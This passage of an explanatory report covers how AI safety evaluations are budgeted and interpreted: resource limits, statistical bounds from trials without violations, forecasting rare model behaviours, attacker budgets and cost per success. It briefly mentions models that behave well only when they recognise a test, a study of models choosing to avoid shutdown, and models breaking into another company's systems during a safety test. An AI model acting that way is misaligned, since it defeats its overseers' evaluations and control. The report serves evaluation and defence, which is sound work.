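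Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points while the score rose by almost 4. Attempts that no longer failed because of these errors can explain at most 1.6 points of this rise. The rest came from approaches that work only with plenty of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy tests. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing the usual Python data tools, and under strict limits the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. The choice of limit can therefore affect which model looks more capable.

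The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the usual memory.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose by 5 to 10 points across several models when both the memory and time limits were removed. Most of the gain came from a handful of tasks that repeatedly timed out under the limits but that agents solved reliably without them. In the logs, slow model replies and repeated requests also used up time that the agents needed for the task.

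Anthropic advises evaluators to specify both the resources a run is guaranteed and the limit at which it is killed, and to set them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance. It also suggests being sceptical of leads under 3 points unless the test set-ups match.

These experiments measured ordinary programming skills, but evaluators also test hacking agents in containers. An agent that needs a lot of memory to analyse a program or crack a password could fail because of its container's memory limit, whereas a real attacker could rent a larger machine.

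### When the test machine stops listening

The computer that runs the evaluation software can also fail, even when the model shows no sign of trouble. An entry in METR's *Runbook* describes a large evaluation in which 25% of about 297,000 calls to models failed. In 73,455 cases, the evaluation software timed out waiting for a reply. Only 37 calls failed because a provider had limited the number of requests.

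The providers had answered, but the machine running the evaluation was so short of processor time or memory that it couldn't read the replies before its own deadline. It then resent the requests, which added to its load. It would work normally for hours, then lose 50% to 100% of its calls for hours, until it ran out of memory, restarted and began the cycle again. Three times, the fault went unnoticed for about 10 hours.

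Every lost reply still used tokens, so a token count based on the provider's records would include text that the agents never received and overstate how much of the budget they could use. If an attempt has a time limit, waiting for these replies also uses up part of it. An evaluator who saw only the final scores could mistake the resulting failures for a lack of ability.

The fault is easy to recognise once someone looks for it, because calls to every model and provider time out together while the providers record completed replies. METR now has automatic alarms for it. One goes off when the system has throttled the evaluation software's processor use at least 60% of the time for ten minutes, and another when many calls time out within a few minutes. Remedies include giving the machine more processor time and starting fewer containers at once.

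### Eight hours for every task

Time limits can strongly affect agent benchmark results even when the test machine works properly. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), by the Terminal-Bench team, reports that more than half of all failed attempts timed out. The share was 68% with the scaffold Claude Code and 18% with Gemini CLI. The researchers also tried limits up to 32 times as long. At the longest limit, few attempts timed out except those by small models, so most of the remaining failures had other causes. The gaps between scaffolds also changed with the time limit, and the paper calls any fixed budget "an arbitrary operating point".

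For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers reset the limits with Anthropic's method. They ran the tasks with far more resources than necessary, then chose limits that did not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the most capable models rarely or never reach. Claude Sonnet 5 still reached it sometimes, and used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

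How much a model can do within a limit set in hours still depends on the speed of the server that runs it. In eight hours, a model that writes 50 tokens per second can produce at most 1.4 million tokens, and one that writes 200 can produce 5.8 million. The difference doesn't matter if the limit is generous enough for both, but the maintainers could check this only for current models.

The maintainers now give the benchmark a new main version number whenever the agents' resources change. Developers then have to rerun their models, because scores obtained under the old limits can't be compared with new ones.

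## What can be inferred from trials that found no violation?

If a team tests a system on sound hardware, gives every trial an ample budget and finds no violation, it can use the number of trials to estimate a likely upper limit on how often the system fails. This estimate holds as long as the trials resemble the conditions the safety claim covers.

### The exact bound and the rule of three

Assume, as in the formula for repeated attacks, that each trial has the same independent chance *p* of a violation. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which all *n* trials would come out clean only 5% of the time:

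(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Even with a low bound on its failure rate, a widely used system can still fail many times.

| Clean trials | Exact bound | Rule of three | Failures in ten million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
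| 300 | 0.994% | 1% | about 99,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% | about 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.00999% | 0.01% | about 1,000 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 0.00001% | about 1 |

The 95% confidence level means that if the true violation rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such tests would find no violation. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound.

For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a test of this kind on the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The software's failure rate had to be below 1 in 1,000 demands, and showing this with 99% confidence takes 4,603 demands without a failure. The power company agreed to run 5,000 on a simulator.

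### Will the next trials be clean too?

People who rely on a system usually want to know how likely it is to work for the next month or year. Bayesian statistics can give that probability, but it needs a *prior*, a description of how likely each failure rate seemed before the test.

The simplest prior is *uniform*, which treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* clean trials, the density of *p* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance that the next *m* trials are clean as well is the average of (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup> over that density:

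∫ (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*+*m*</sup> d*p* = (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

Assuming a uniform prior on the violation rate, after 300 trials with no violation, the probability that the next trial is also clean is 301/302. The probability that the next 300 are all clean is 301/601, or about one half, and for the next ten million it is about 0.003%.

Littlewood and Wright warn against treating a bound as the true failure rate. An engineer who is 99% sure that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 still has a 1% chance of being wrong. The bound doesn't show how high the rate would be in that case, which also affects the chance of a year without failures.

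### How much the prior matters

Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992), in *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, derived formulas that combine a clean random test with prior assumptions about the failure rate and with information about which inputs are common in use. A convenient choice of prior is the beta distribution, which appeared earlier as a way to describe how targets differ. With parameters *α* and *β*, the expected failure rate after *n* clean trials is

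*α* / (*α* + *β* + *n*)

The prior therefore has the same weight as *α* + *β* imaginary earlier trials, of which *α* failed. *Software Testing by Statistical Methods* (Banks, Dashiell and colleagues, 1998) calls that sum the prior sample size. The uniform prior has *α* = *β* = 1, so it counts as two trials, and 300 clean trials lower the expected rate from 50% to 0.33%. A confident developer might start with *α* = 1 and *β* = 9,999, which gives an expected rate of 0.01%. The same 300 trials lower that rate only to 0.0097%, so almost all of the developer's confidence comes from the prior.

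A uniform prior over the failure rate implies a 90% chance that the system fails more than one time in ten, although it may look neutral. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results*, point out that there is more than one way to describe ignorance. Someone might instead consider a failure rate between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 as likely as one between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on. They think this is closer to how people usually reason about software. An assessor may also give some probability to the system having no faults at all.

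The table shows what four assessors would conclude from the same 300 trials without a violation. "Equal by powers of ten" refers to the second kind of ignorance, in which the assessor considers the violation rate equally likely to fall within each power of ten between one in a million and 1.

| Belief before the test | Next 300 clean | Next ten million clean |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 0.003% |
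| Equal by powers of ten | 91% | less than 0.0001% |
| 50% chance of no faults, otherwise uniform | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| 50% chance of no faults, otherwise equal by powers of ten | 97% | 65% |

The 99.7% depends on two strong assumptions. One is that the system has an even chance of being faultless, which Bertolino and Strigini consider implausible in many fields, though possible for simple software built under strict quality control. The other is that any fault would cause failures so often that 300 trials would almost certainly reveal it. Neither is reasonable for a chatbot's safeguards, given that the AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

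### Why testing alone can't show very low failure rates

Civil aviation often requires that a catastrophic failure happen less than once in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

Their argument uses the Bayesian result above, with hours in place of trials. An observer who starts without useful prior knowledge and sees *t* hours without failure should expect an even chance of another *t* hours without failure. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours would therefore require watching a billion of them first. Stronger prior beliefs shorten the test, but the conclusion then depends mostly on those beliefs. An engineer who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million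 more must more or less believe before testing that the system will run that long without failure.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion from the time testing would take. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, a single copy would run for about 1.14 million years before its first failure, and even 10,000 copies running side by side would take about 114 years to produce one.

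Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the test enough. Frequent faults tend to show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the system less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which one program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the aviation target, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

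They found one exception, for systems that rarely receive an input but that engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time is 16 days. Tests of language models can resemble this case, because a developer can run many copies at once. Thirty million prompts with replies of 1,000 tokens come to 30 billion tokens, not far above the 21.6 billion that Claude Sonnet 5 used in its Terminal-Bench run. But if each trial is a long agent task that uses 50 million tokens, even 3,000 trials would take 150 billion.

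Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and agreed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They argued that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test software works and whether it detects every failure. If a grader misses half of all violations, the upper bound on the violation rate doubles, however many prompts the developer sends.

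They also rejected the fixed limits that others had attributed to them, such as a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. In their view, the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing is feasible.

### Adding other evidence

Engineers who can't test for long enough often cite how the system was built as further evidence. Suppose a development method has succeeded on all ten of its earlier projects. With a uniform prior, its chance of success on the next one is 11/12, which leaves a risk of about 8%. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, because the new project may differ from the old ones. Adding such a record to a test that found no failures raises confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude that aviation would need.

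A mathematical proof can establish more than trials can, but it covers a description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match reality. For example, a verified neural network can still violate the proven property because of rounding, as described in the previous section.

Engineers can also combine imperfect safeguards. The reactor software only had to keep its failure rate to 1 in 1,000 because a simpler, separate system backed it up. Suppose a chatbot answers 1 in 1,000 harmful requests and a filter misses 1 in 1,000 harmful answers. If the two fail independently, a harmful answer gets through once in a million harmful requests, and about 3,000 trials of each without a failure would support each rate with 95% confidence. But experiments with separately written versions of the same software have shown that inputs that are hard for one program tend to be hard for another. If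 the filter misses 10% of the harmful answers that the chatbot actually gives, the combined rate is 1 in 10,000.

Assessors can seldom justify a complete prior distribution, but they may be able to defend one statement about it. *Conservative Bayesian inference* gives the least favourable result across all priors that fit that statement. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2023) extends this method.

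Suppose an assessor is 50% confident before testing that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and needs it to be at most 1 in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts half its weight at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other half just above 1 in 1,000. After *n* clean independent trials, the assessor's confidence that the system meets the requirement is at least

0.9999<sup>*n*</sup> / (0.9999<sup>*n*</sup> + 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>)

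This is 57% after 300 trials and 94% after 3,000. The assessor still has to defend the initial 50%, but readers can see exactly what the assessment assumes.

### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume that the trials are a random sample of real use. The reactor's owner had a simulator that both sides accepted as representative. Red teams have nothing similar, because they choose prompts they expect to cause trouble. The failure rate they measure may be far higher than ordinary users would see and far lower than a better attacker would achieve. A bound that holds on average can also be too low for a particular group. If 30 of 300 clean trials were medical questions, the upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5% for someone who asks only medical questions, compared with 1% overall.

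A model that can tell a test from real use breaks the assumption more seriously. Suppose it always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises a share *r* of the trials. Only the other (1 − *r*)*n* trials provide any evidence, so the upper bound on its failure rate in real use becomes roughly

3 / [(1 − *r*)*n*]

If the model recognises 90% of 3,000 trials as tests, the bound is 1% instead of 0.1%. If it recognises all of them, there is no bound, and more trials of the same kind would not help. The evaluator has to estimate *r* separately, but a model may recognise a test without showing it.

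Trials that resemble each other are not independent. A red team might try 20 ideas in 15 wordings each and count 300 attempts. If all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the team has made only 20 independent trials, and the bound is 13.9%. Banks and colleagues argue that related successes should not be a problem in a demanding test that covers the software's functions well. That may hold for a program with a written list of requirements, but nobody has a complete list of the ways to attack a chatbot.

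Salako and Zhao show that if an assessor doubts that test outcomes are independent and starts with too little confidence in a system, a long enough run of successes lowers that confidence. This happens because a long run of successes has two possible explanations. The system may rarely fail, or its successes and failures may come in long streaks, in which case a system with a high failure rate can also produce such a run.

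The calculations also assume a fixed system, but developers usually repair a safeguard after a failed test and test it again. Littlewood and Wright show that repeating the same test is too lenient, because any system that sometimes works will pass eventually. If a chatbot's true failure rate is 1%, it passes a test of 300 trials about 5% of the time. A developer who submits 14 such versions has about a 50% chance that at least one passes.

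Their alternative is to keep counting earlier failures after a repair. In the reactor example, their Bayesian version of the test initially requires 4,602 demands without failure. If the software fails on demand 1,000, the repaired version has to complete 5,635 demands without failure, but only 2,033 if the failure came on the last demand. The rule does not account for the possibility that the repair introduces a worse fault.

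Finally, an attacker can choose the inputs. Suppose a safeguard fails on one prompt in a billion. Random trials would probably never include such a prompt, and ordinary users would almost never enter one. But an attacker who finds one can use it every time, so the failure rate for that attacker is close to 100%. A test in which attackers found no violation therefore puts an upper bound only on the success rate of further attempts of the same kind by people of similar skill.

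### Estimating what a search has missed

The rule of three uses only the number of trials, but a search usually produces more information. Fuzzing, which runs software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and checks for crashes, offers one way to use that information. In *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018), Marcel Böhme writes that users of fuzzers want to know what assurance they get from a campaign that finds no bugs, and when they can safely stop.

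Böhme's answer borrows from ecology. A biologist who keeps catching species for the first time knows that many others remain unseen. In *STADS* (2018), a species can be a path through the program, meaning the sequence of instructions that an input causes it to carry out. The *residual risk* is the chance that the next input discovers a new species. A method called the Good–Turing estimator puts it at

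*f*<sub>1</sub> / *n*

where *n* is the number of inputs so far and *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of species that have appeared exactly once. If 10 million inputs have produced 20 paths that appeared only once, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about 2 in a million. As long as any bug would show up as a new path, the chance of finding a bug is no higher.

Even a small risk per input adds up when a fuzzer tries many inputs per second. After 100 hours of one campaign in *STADS*, a rough estimate of the chance that an input would find a new path was 2 in 100 million, based on how long the latest new path had taken to appear. At that rate, a fuzzer that tries 1,000 inputs per second would find a new path about every 14 hours.

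Many fuzzers also adapt by altering inputs that reached new code, so the chance of a new discovery changes during the search. In 2021 Böhme, Danushka Liyanage and Valentin Wüstholz found that estimators designed for fuzzers that don't adapt substantially underestimate the risk for those that do. An engineer who relied on these estimators might stop orders of magnitude too early.

A red team could apply the same estimate to kinds of attack. If 60 of its 300 attempts each used an idea that appeared in no other attempt, the estimated chance that the next attempt uses a new idea is 20%, so the team is far from running out of ideas. If every idea appeared many times, the estimate is close to zero. That would mean only that this team has run out of ideas, since another team might have different ones.

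A 2020 study by Böhme and Brandon Falk used more than four years of processor time to measure how much computing power it takes to find more bugs in almost 300 open-source programs. Twice as many machines found the same bugs in half the time. Finding additional bugs in the same time took much more computing power, and each new bug might require twice as many machines as the last.

Suppose a program has one bug triggered by about 1 in 1,000 inputs, another by 1 in 2,000, another by 1 in 4,000, and so on. Each time the budget of inputs doubles, a fuzzer can then expect to find about one more bug, so finding ten more would take roughly 1,000 times the budget. If the fuzzer finds nothing new after twice as many inputs, it may have missed only the one bug expected from that doubling, and many rarer ones may remain.

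### Forecasting failures too rare to see

With language models, a tester can also measure how close a model came to a violation. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a given prompt produces a certain behaviour the prompt's *elicitation probability*. The rule of three does not use these probabilities and treats all the prompts that the model refused alike.

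Jones and colleagues try to predict the highest elicitation probability among a large number of prompts from a much smaller sample:

1. They measure the elicitation probability *p* of each prompt in the sample. For a fixed harmful sentence, they can calculate it from the probabilities that the model gives to each word.
2. They convert each *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. They fit a straight line through the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare such a score is.
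4. They extend the line to larger numbers of prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics used to predict the largest floods from records of smaller ones. The line implies that −ln *p* for the most dangerous prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10<sup>−6</sup>, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, it will be about 2.67 for 10,000 prompts, a probability of 1 in 460, and 1.78 for 100,000 prompts, or 1 in 60. A tester who sent each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no violation.

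The main experiment covered requests for help with 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A model without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts for each one. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. They did this for two Claude models and their base versions, and compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

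| Result | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so a minority must have been far off. The extreme-value method's forecasts were also too low only about half as often as the bell curve's, and underestimates are the errors that matter most for safety.

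Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many ways. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for a revealing keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether some prompt would succeed more than half the time.

The researchers also studied misaligned actions, such as avoiding a shutdown. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 different sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about what it would do. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were wrong by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for forecasts that used the bell curve. A model's answer to a multiple-choice question may differ from what it would do as an agent.

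The method deals only with the difference in scale between a test and real use. It assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the later ones, and that attackers don't adapt to the model's replies. The largest collections of prompts were at most 1,000 times the size of the samples, so a forecast for billions of uses extends the line well beyond the range in which it was checked. The line is fitted to ten prompts, so a few unusual ones can shift it considerably. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release, when the prompts come from actual users, so that developers can correct the forecast as evidence arrives.

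## How large a budget does a safety claim need?

Before a model is released, someone has to decide when to stop searching for violations. Evaluators disagree about how to choose that point. Some want to spend as much as a wealthy attacker could, some prefer a budget small enough that anyone can repeat the search, and others want to fit the budget to a particular attacker.

### Spending as much as an attacker could

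Brown (2026) says in *RL for LLMs* that tests for catastrophic risks typically use less than $100 of computing, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million. These are rough figures from lecture slides, but even if each were wrong by a factor of ten, the state could still spend at least 1,000 times as much as the tester.

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the moral philosopher Toby Ord considers a gap of the same size. He points out that someone could use 100,000 times the normal amount of compute on a few important tasks, because they would not have to pay for it on every task. As a rule of thumb, he counts each tenfold increase in the compute used to run a model as about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in the compute used to train it. A 100,000-fold increase is five tenfold increases, so it would be worth about 3.5 tenfold increases in training compute, or roughly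 3,000 times as much. MIRI later estimated nearly the same exchange rate.

If this is right, laws that identify dangerous models by the amount of computing used in training could also miss some of them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations performs like one trained with 10<sup>27</sup> when a user runs it with 10,000 times the usual computing. But Ord also notes that many methods of using extra computing reach a plateau, so a model as old as GPT-4 might not benefit from most of a 100,000-fold increase.

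In *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute*, Cerruti lists ways an attacker could spend money besides running the same agent for longer, such as generating many variants of a prompt, using other models to improve an attack, and shifting compute to whatever looks most promising. A large enough payoff justifies spending heavily on all of these. Cerruti therefore wants evaluators to estimate the risk at different levels of attacker effort, including levels above those they tested.

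Nobody can test at $10 million per attempt, since five attempts at each of ten tasks would cost $500 million. An attacker needs only one success against one target, but an evaluator has to cover many tasks and repeat each one. Projecting the curve doesn't solve this. A budget of $10 million is about 20 doublings above one of $10. In the earlier example, the success rate was 30% with 50 million tokens and rose by 5.4 points per doubling, so the projection would reach 100% after only 13 more doublings. It would imply success on every task at $10 million, which isn't credible.

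Evaluators can save money by raising the budget in stages, and only for the tasks the model failed. If the model completes a dangerous task for $10, they already know it can do that task.

### A small budget that anyone can repeat

In *CTO* (2026), the robotics security researcher Víctor Mayoral-Vilches presents a small hacking model and tests it on Cybench, which the paper divides into 171 subtasks. Each model gets one attempt per subtask, with at most five steps, 200,000 input tokens and 32,000 output tokens. The paper argues that a Cybench score without a stated budget "measures the budget as much as the model". It criticises OpenAI for counting a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, without stating the token limit or scaffold needed to repeat the test.

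*AI Agents That Matter* shows that calling a model several times can raise its accuracy, and that simple agents built this way beat many complicated ones on a programming benchmark at much lower cost. If benchmarks ignore cost, researchers have a reason to build extremely expensive agents to lead the ranking.

But these arguments are about comparing systems, and a small budget can be very misleading about risk. Under the five-step limit, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 29.2% of the subtasks, while Mistral Large 4 solved 54.4% and the largest model from Mayoral-Vilches's own company solved 56.1%. It would be reckless to conclude that Opus 5.5 is about half as dangerous as the other two, because the test doesn't show what it would do with 500 steps. Another model, Kolibri-1, left 117 of the 171 subtasks unanswered when its five steps ran out. Its score was 4 or 9 subtasks, depending on how the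 software extracted the answers.

Mayoral-Vilches describes the paper's scores as floors and accepts that the best of many attempts is a legitimate upper bound for governing risk, though "upper bound" is too strong if scores are still rising with more attempts. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) call measurements of peak hacking ability useful but incomplete, and compare models at several fixed levels of cost. They also apply this approach to defenders, who pay for every step of reasoning and every search through a network's records.

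### What does one success cost?

In *When Success Rates Mislead*, the security firm Irregular, which worked with AISI on the March study, proposes measuring the *expected cost per success*. This is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If each run costs $1 and 1% of runs succeed, a success costs $100 on average. The table gives Irregular's results for a leading model on two of its private challenges.

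| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Average cost of a successful run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a misused encryption scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Success rates this low look reassuring, but many criminals could afford $965. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat both challenges as practically solved.

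The 4.16% success rate could come from a single success in 24 runs. If it did, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success could be anywhere from $190 to $38,000. The cost per success is also an average, so an attacker who wants a 95% chance of at least one success has to budget about three times as much.

In the second challenge, successful runs cost far less than the average run, so most of the money went to failed runs. The limit on each run therefore strongly affects the cost per success. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at a hard task, and tokens cost 20 cents per million. One attempt succeeds after 4 million tokens, three after 8 million, six after 15 million, four after 30 million and one after 80 million. The other 85 never succeed and use all the tokens they are allowed.

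| Token limit per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 1 | $100 | $100 |
| 10 million | 4 | $198 | $49 |
| 20 million | 10 | $384 | $38 |
| 50 million | 14 | $908 | $65 |
| 100 million | 15 | $1,764 | $118 |

A low limit stops almost every attempt too early, and a high one lets hopeless attempts use up most of the money. AISI and Irregular found the same fall and rise in cost on their difficult challenges and suggest using the lowest point to choose a budget. That point is useful for finding an attacker's cheapest plan, but it doesn't show the limit of the model's ability. In the example, it comes at 20 million tokens, where 10% of attempts succeed and the success rate is still rising.

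Runs with high limits can be cheap. AISI's runs, with a limit of 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 turns cost from under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for a few hard ones. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $5,000. That is a lot for a university group, but it is a weak reason for a large AI company to stop at 2 million tokens.

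However, costs depend heavily on the scaffold. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a $22,000 comparison of agent set-ups in which the cost of identical tasks varied by a factor of 33. If the cheapest set-up worked equally well, a success that cost $965 with the most expensive one might cost $29.

### When every attempt fails

If no attempt succeeds, the cost per success is undefined, but the rule of three still gives a lower bound. Suppose *n* independent runs cost *c* each and all fail. With 95% confidence, the success rate is below about 3/*n*, so the cost per success is at least

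*c* / (3/*n*) = *nc* / 3

Irregular contrasts a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 with one that the evaluator abandoned after $2. If the $10,000 paid for enough runs, it supports a claim that a success costs at least about $3,300, a third of the money spent, while the $2 supports almost no claim.

The bound applies only to runs with the same limit, because thousands of short runs can fail where one longer run would succeed.

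### Matching the budget to a threat

The danger in the example with 100 attempts depends heavily on the attacker. A criminal who doesn't care which company gets hacked can retry after each failure. With a limit of 20 million tokens, each success costs this criminal $38 on average, and about $110 gives a 95% chance of at least one. An intelligence service that wants to enter one well-guarded network may get only a single attempt before the defenders notice. Even with 100 million tokens, that attempt has a 15% chance of success, and money for more attempts wouldn't help. Irregular therefore recommends using cost per success for the first kind of threat and the success rate over a few attempts for the second.

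The feedback an agent receives should also fit the threat. McFadyen and colleagues think telling a model whether its answer is correct is most realistic when a real attacker could also find out, for instance by running code. On Humanity's Last Exam, raising the budget from the usual 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 15.5 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, but 8.3 points when they did not. The smaller gain is the better guide for someone planning a chemical synthesis without a laboratory. For someone with a laboratory or an expert adviser, the relevant gain is somewhere in between.

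Evaluators can easily underestimate the attacker, though. Princeton CITP's *The “Bubble” of Risk* warns that an adversary can improve an agent after the evaluation, especially if the model's weights are public or its provider allows customers to train it further. The researchers studied an adversary who spends about $36 on eight hours of access to one high-end graphics chip, and concluded that such improvement is cheaper than many people expect. Irregular suggests adding a buffer to the attacker's budget for this reason. The $10 million problem also returns if the list of attackers includes a state, because evaluators would then have to match a state's budget.

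For release decisions, matching the budget to the threat is still the most defensible of the three approaches, because the developer must name who the claim is about. Others can check and dispute a claim such as "A criminal with $1,000 could not do this." A small fixed budget is better for comparing models, as long as nobody mistakes the score for a safety result. Evaluators often don't have to choose, since one set of long runs also shows approximately how the model would have scored with a smaller budget. To track progress between model generations, McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at equal budgets across a wide range.

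### When does a null result expire?

A claim about a criminal with $1,000 can become false even if the model never changes, because the same money buys a longer search as tokens become cheaper. Irregular imagines that a challenge that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year. Brown suggests that a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. Neither figure is a measurement, and the first implies a tenfold drop while the second implies a 10,000-fold drop.

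Suppose an evaluator spends *S* dollars without a success and prices fall by a factor of *f* each year. After *t* years, the lower bound on the cost per success is

*S* / (3*f*<sup>*t*</sup>)

If the evaluator spent $30,000, the bound starts at $10,000, which is well beyond the criminal's $1,000. The time until the bound falls to $1,000 depends on *f*:

| Yearly fall in price | Time until the bound reaches $1,000 |
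|---|---|
| Half | 3.3 years |
| To a tenth | 1 year |
| To a ten-thousandth | 3 months |

Once that time has passed, the old test no longer supports the claim. The claim might still be true, but showing it would take a more expensive test. Irregular suggests repeating tests regularly, or reporting token counts along with the cost so that readers can recalculate the cost at current prices.

Brown's estimate is about capabilities in general, and the price of running one particular model may fall more slowly. A capability often becomes cheap because a newer, more efficient model appears, and a test of the old model did not cover the new one. If a model's weights are secret, the developer sets the price and can withdraw the model, whereas anyone can keep running a model with public weights as hardware gets cheaper.

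Expensive tests are also useful because prices are falling. Brown argues that very large runs show today what ordinary users will be able to do later, which leaves time to prepare.

### Days instead of weeks

Evaluators can run out of time before they run out of money. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reported that some outside testers had far less time with new models before release than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Testers often share a single connection to the model with a cap on its use, so they reach the cap quickly and can't run large or thorough evaluations before release.

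Five attempts at each of AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with 50 million tokens per attempt, could take up to 17.75 billion tokens. If the connection is capped at 2 million tokens per minute, that is about six days of continuous use, or about 12 days for each of two teams sharing it equally. A team with three days would have to cut the token limit, the number of attempts or the number of tasks.

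Some tests can't be sped up by a faster connection. Brown notes that the only sure way to find out how an agent behaves after a month of work is to run it for a month.

The testers Axios interviewed described other gaps. A client had asked EquiStamp, a testing company run by Chris Canal, for a harder hacking benchmark based on serious unpublished flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would have to bid against foreign governments for it. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said evaluators struggle to work out how a model that knows it is being tested would behave elsewhere. Chan said the testing periods are short and access is limited because companies give access voluntarily and testers have to stay on good terms with them.

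More testing time just before release may also come too late. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. A week before the article, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test.

### What the EU's code asks for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most advanced models, comes close to the threat-matched position. Developers who sign it agree to elicit a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could, and to match the scaffolds and tools they expect ordinary users to have. The code mentions adjusting test-time compute as one way to do this.

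It has specific demands about resources:

- Evaluation teams should have enough time, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.
- Their computing budget should allow long runs, parallel runs and repeats.
- They need engineering support to find software faults and refusals that lower the score artificially.

Outside evaluators should also have adequate time and resources. A developer can do without outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already judged safe, or if an early search finds nobody qualified.

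Testers who get only a few days have much less time than the 20 business days the code describes as appropriate. This doesn't prove that any company broke its commitments, because Axios doesn't name the models, and the 20 days also cover designing the tests and analysing the results. The code's biggest gap is that it sets no minimum budget in tokens or money. A developer can call almost any computing budget "adequate" unless it also has to say which misusers it considered and what they could afford.

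### Attempts and margins in company tests

Developers' own test reports have used very different budgets. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) found that Anthropic reported the best of 30 attempts on hacking tasks and OpenAI the best of 12. It found no mention of repeated attempts from Google DeepMind. A model with a 5% chance of solving each task on every attempt would solve 79% of tasks within 30 attempts and 46% within 12. Two companies could therefore publish very different scores for equally capable models.

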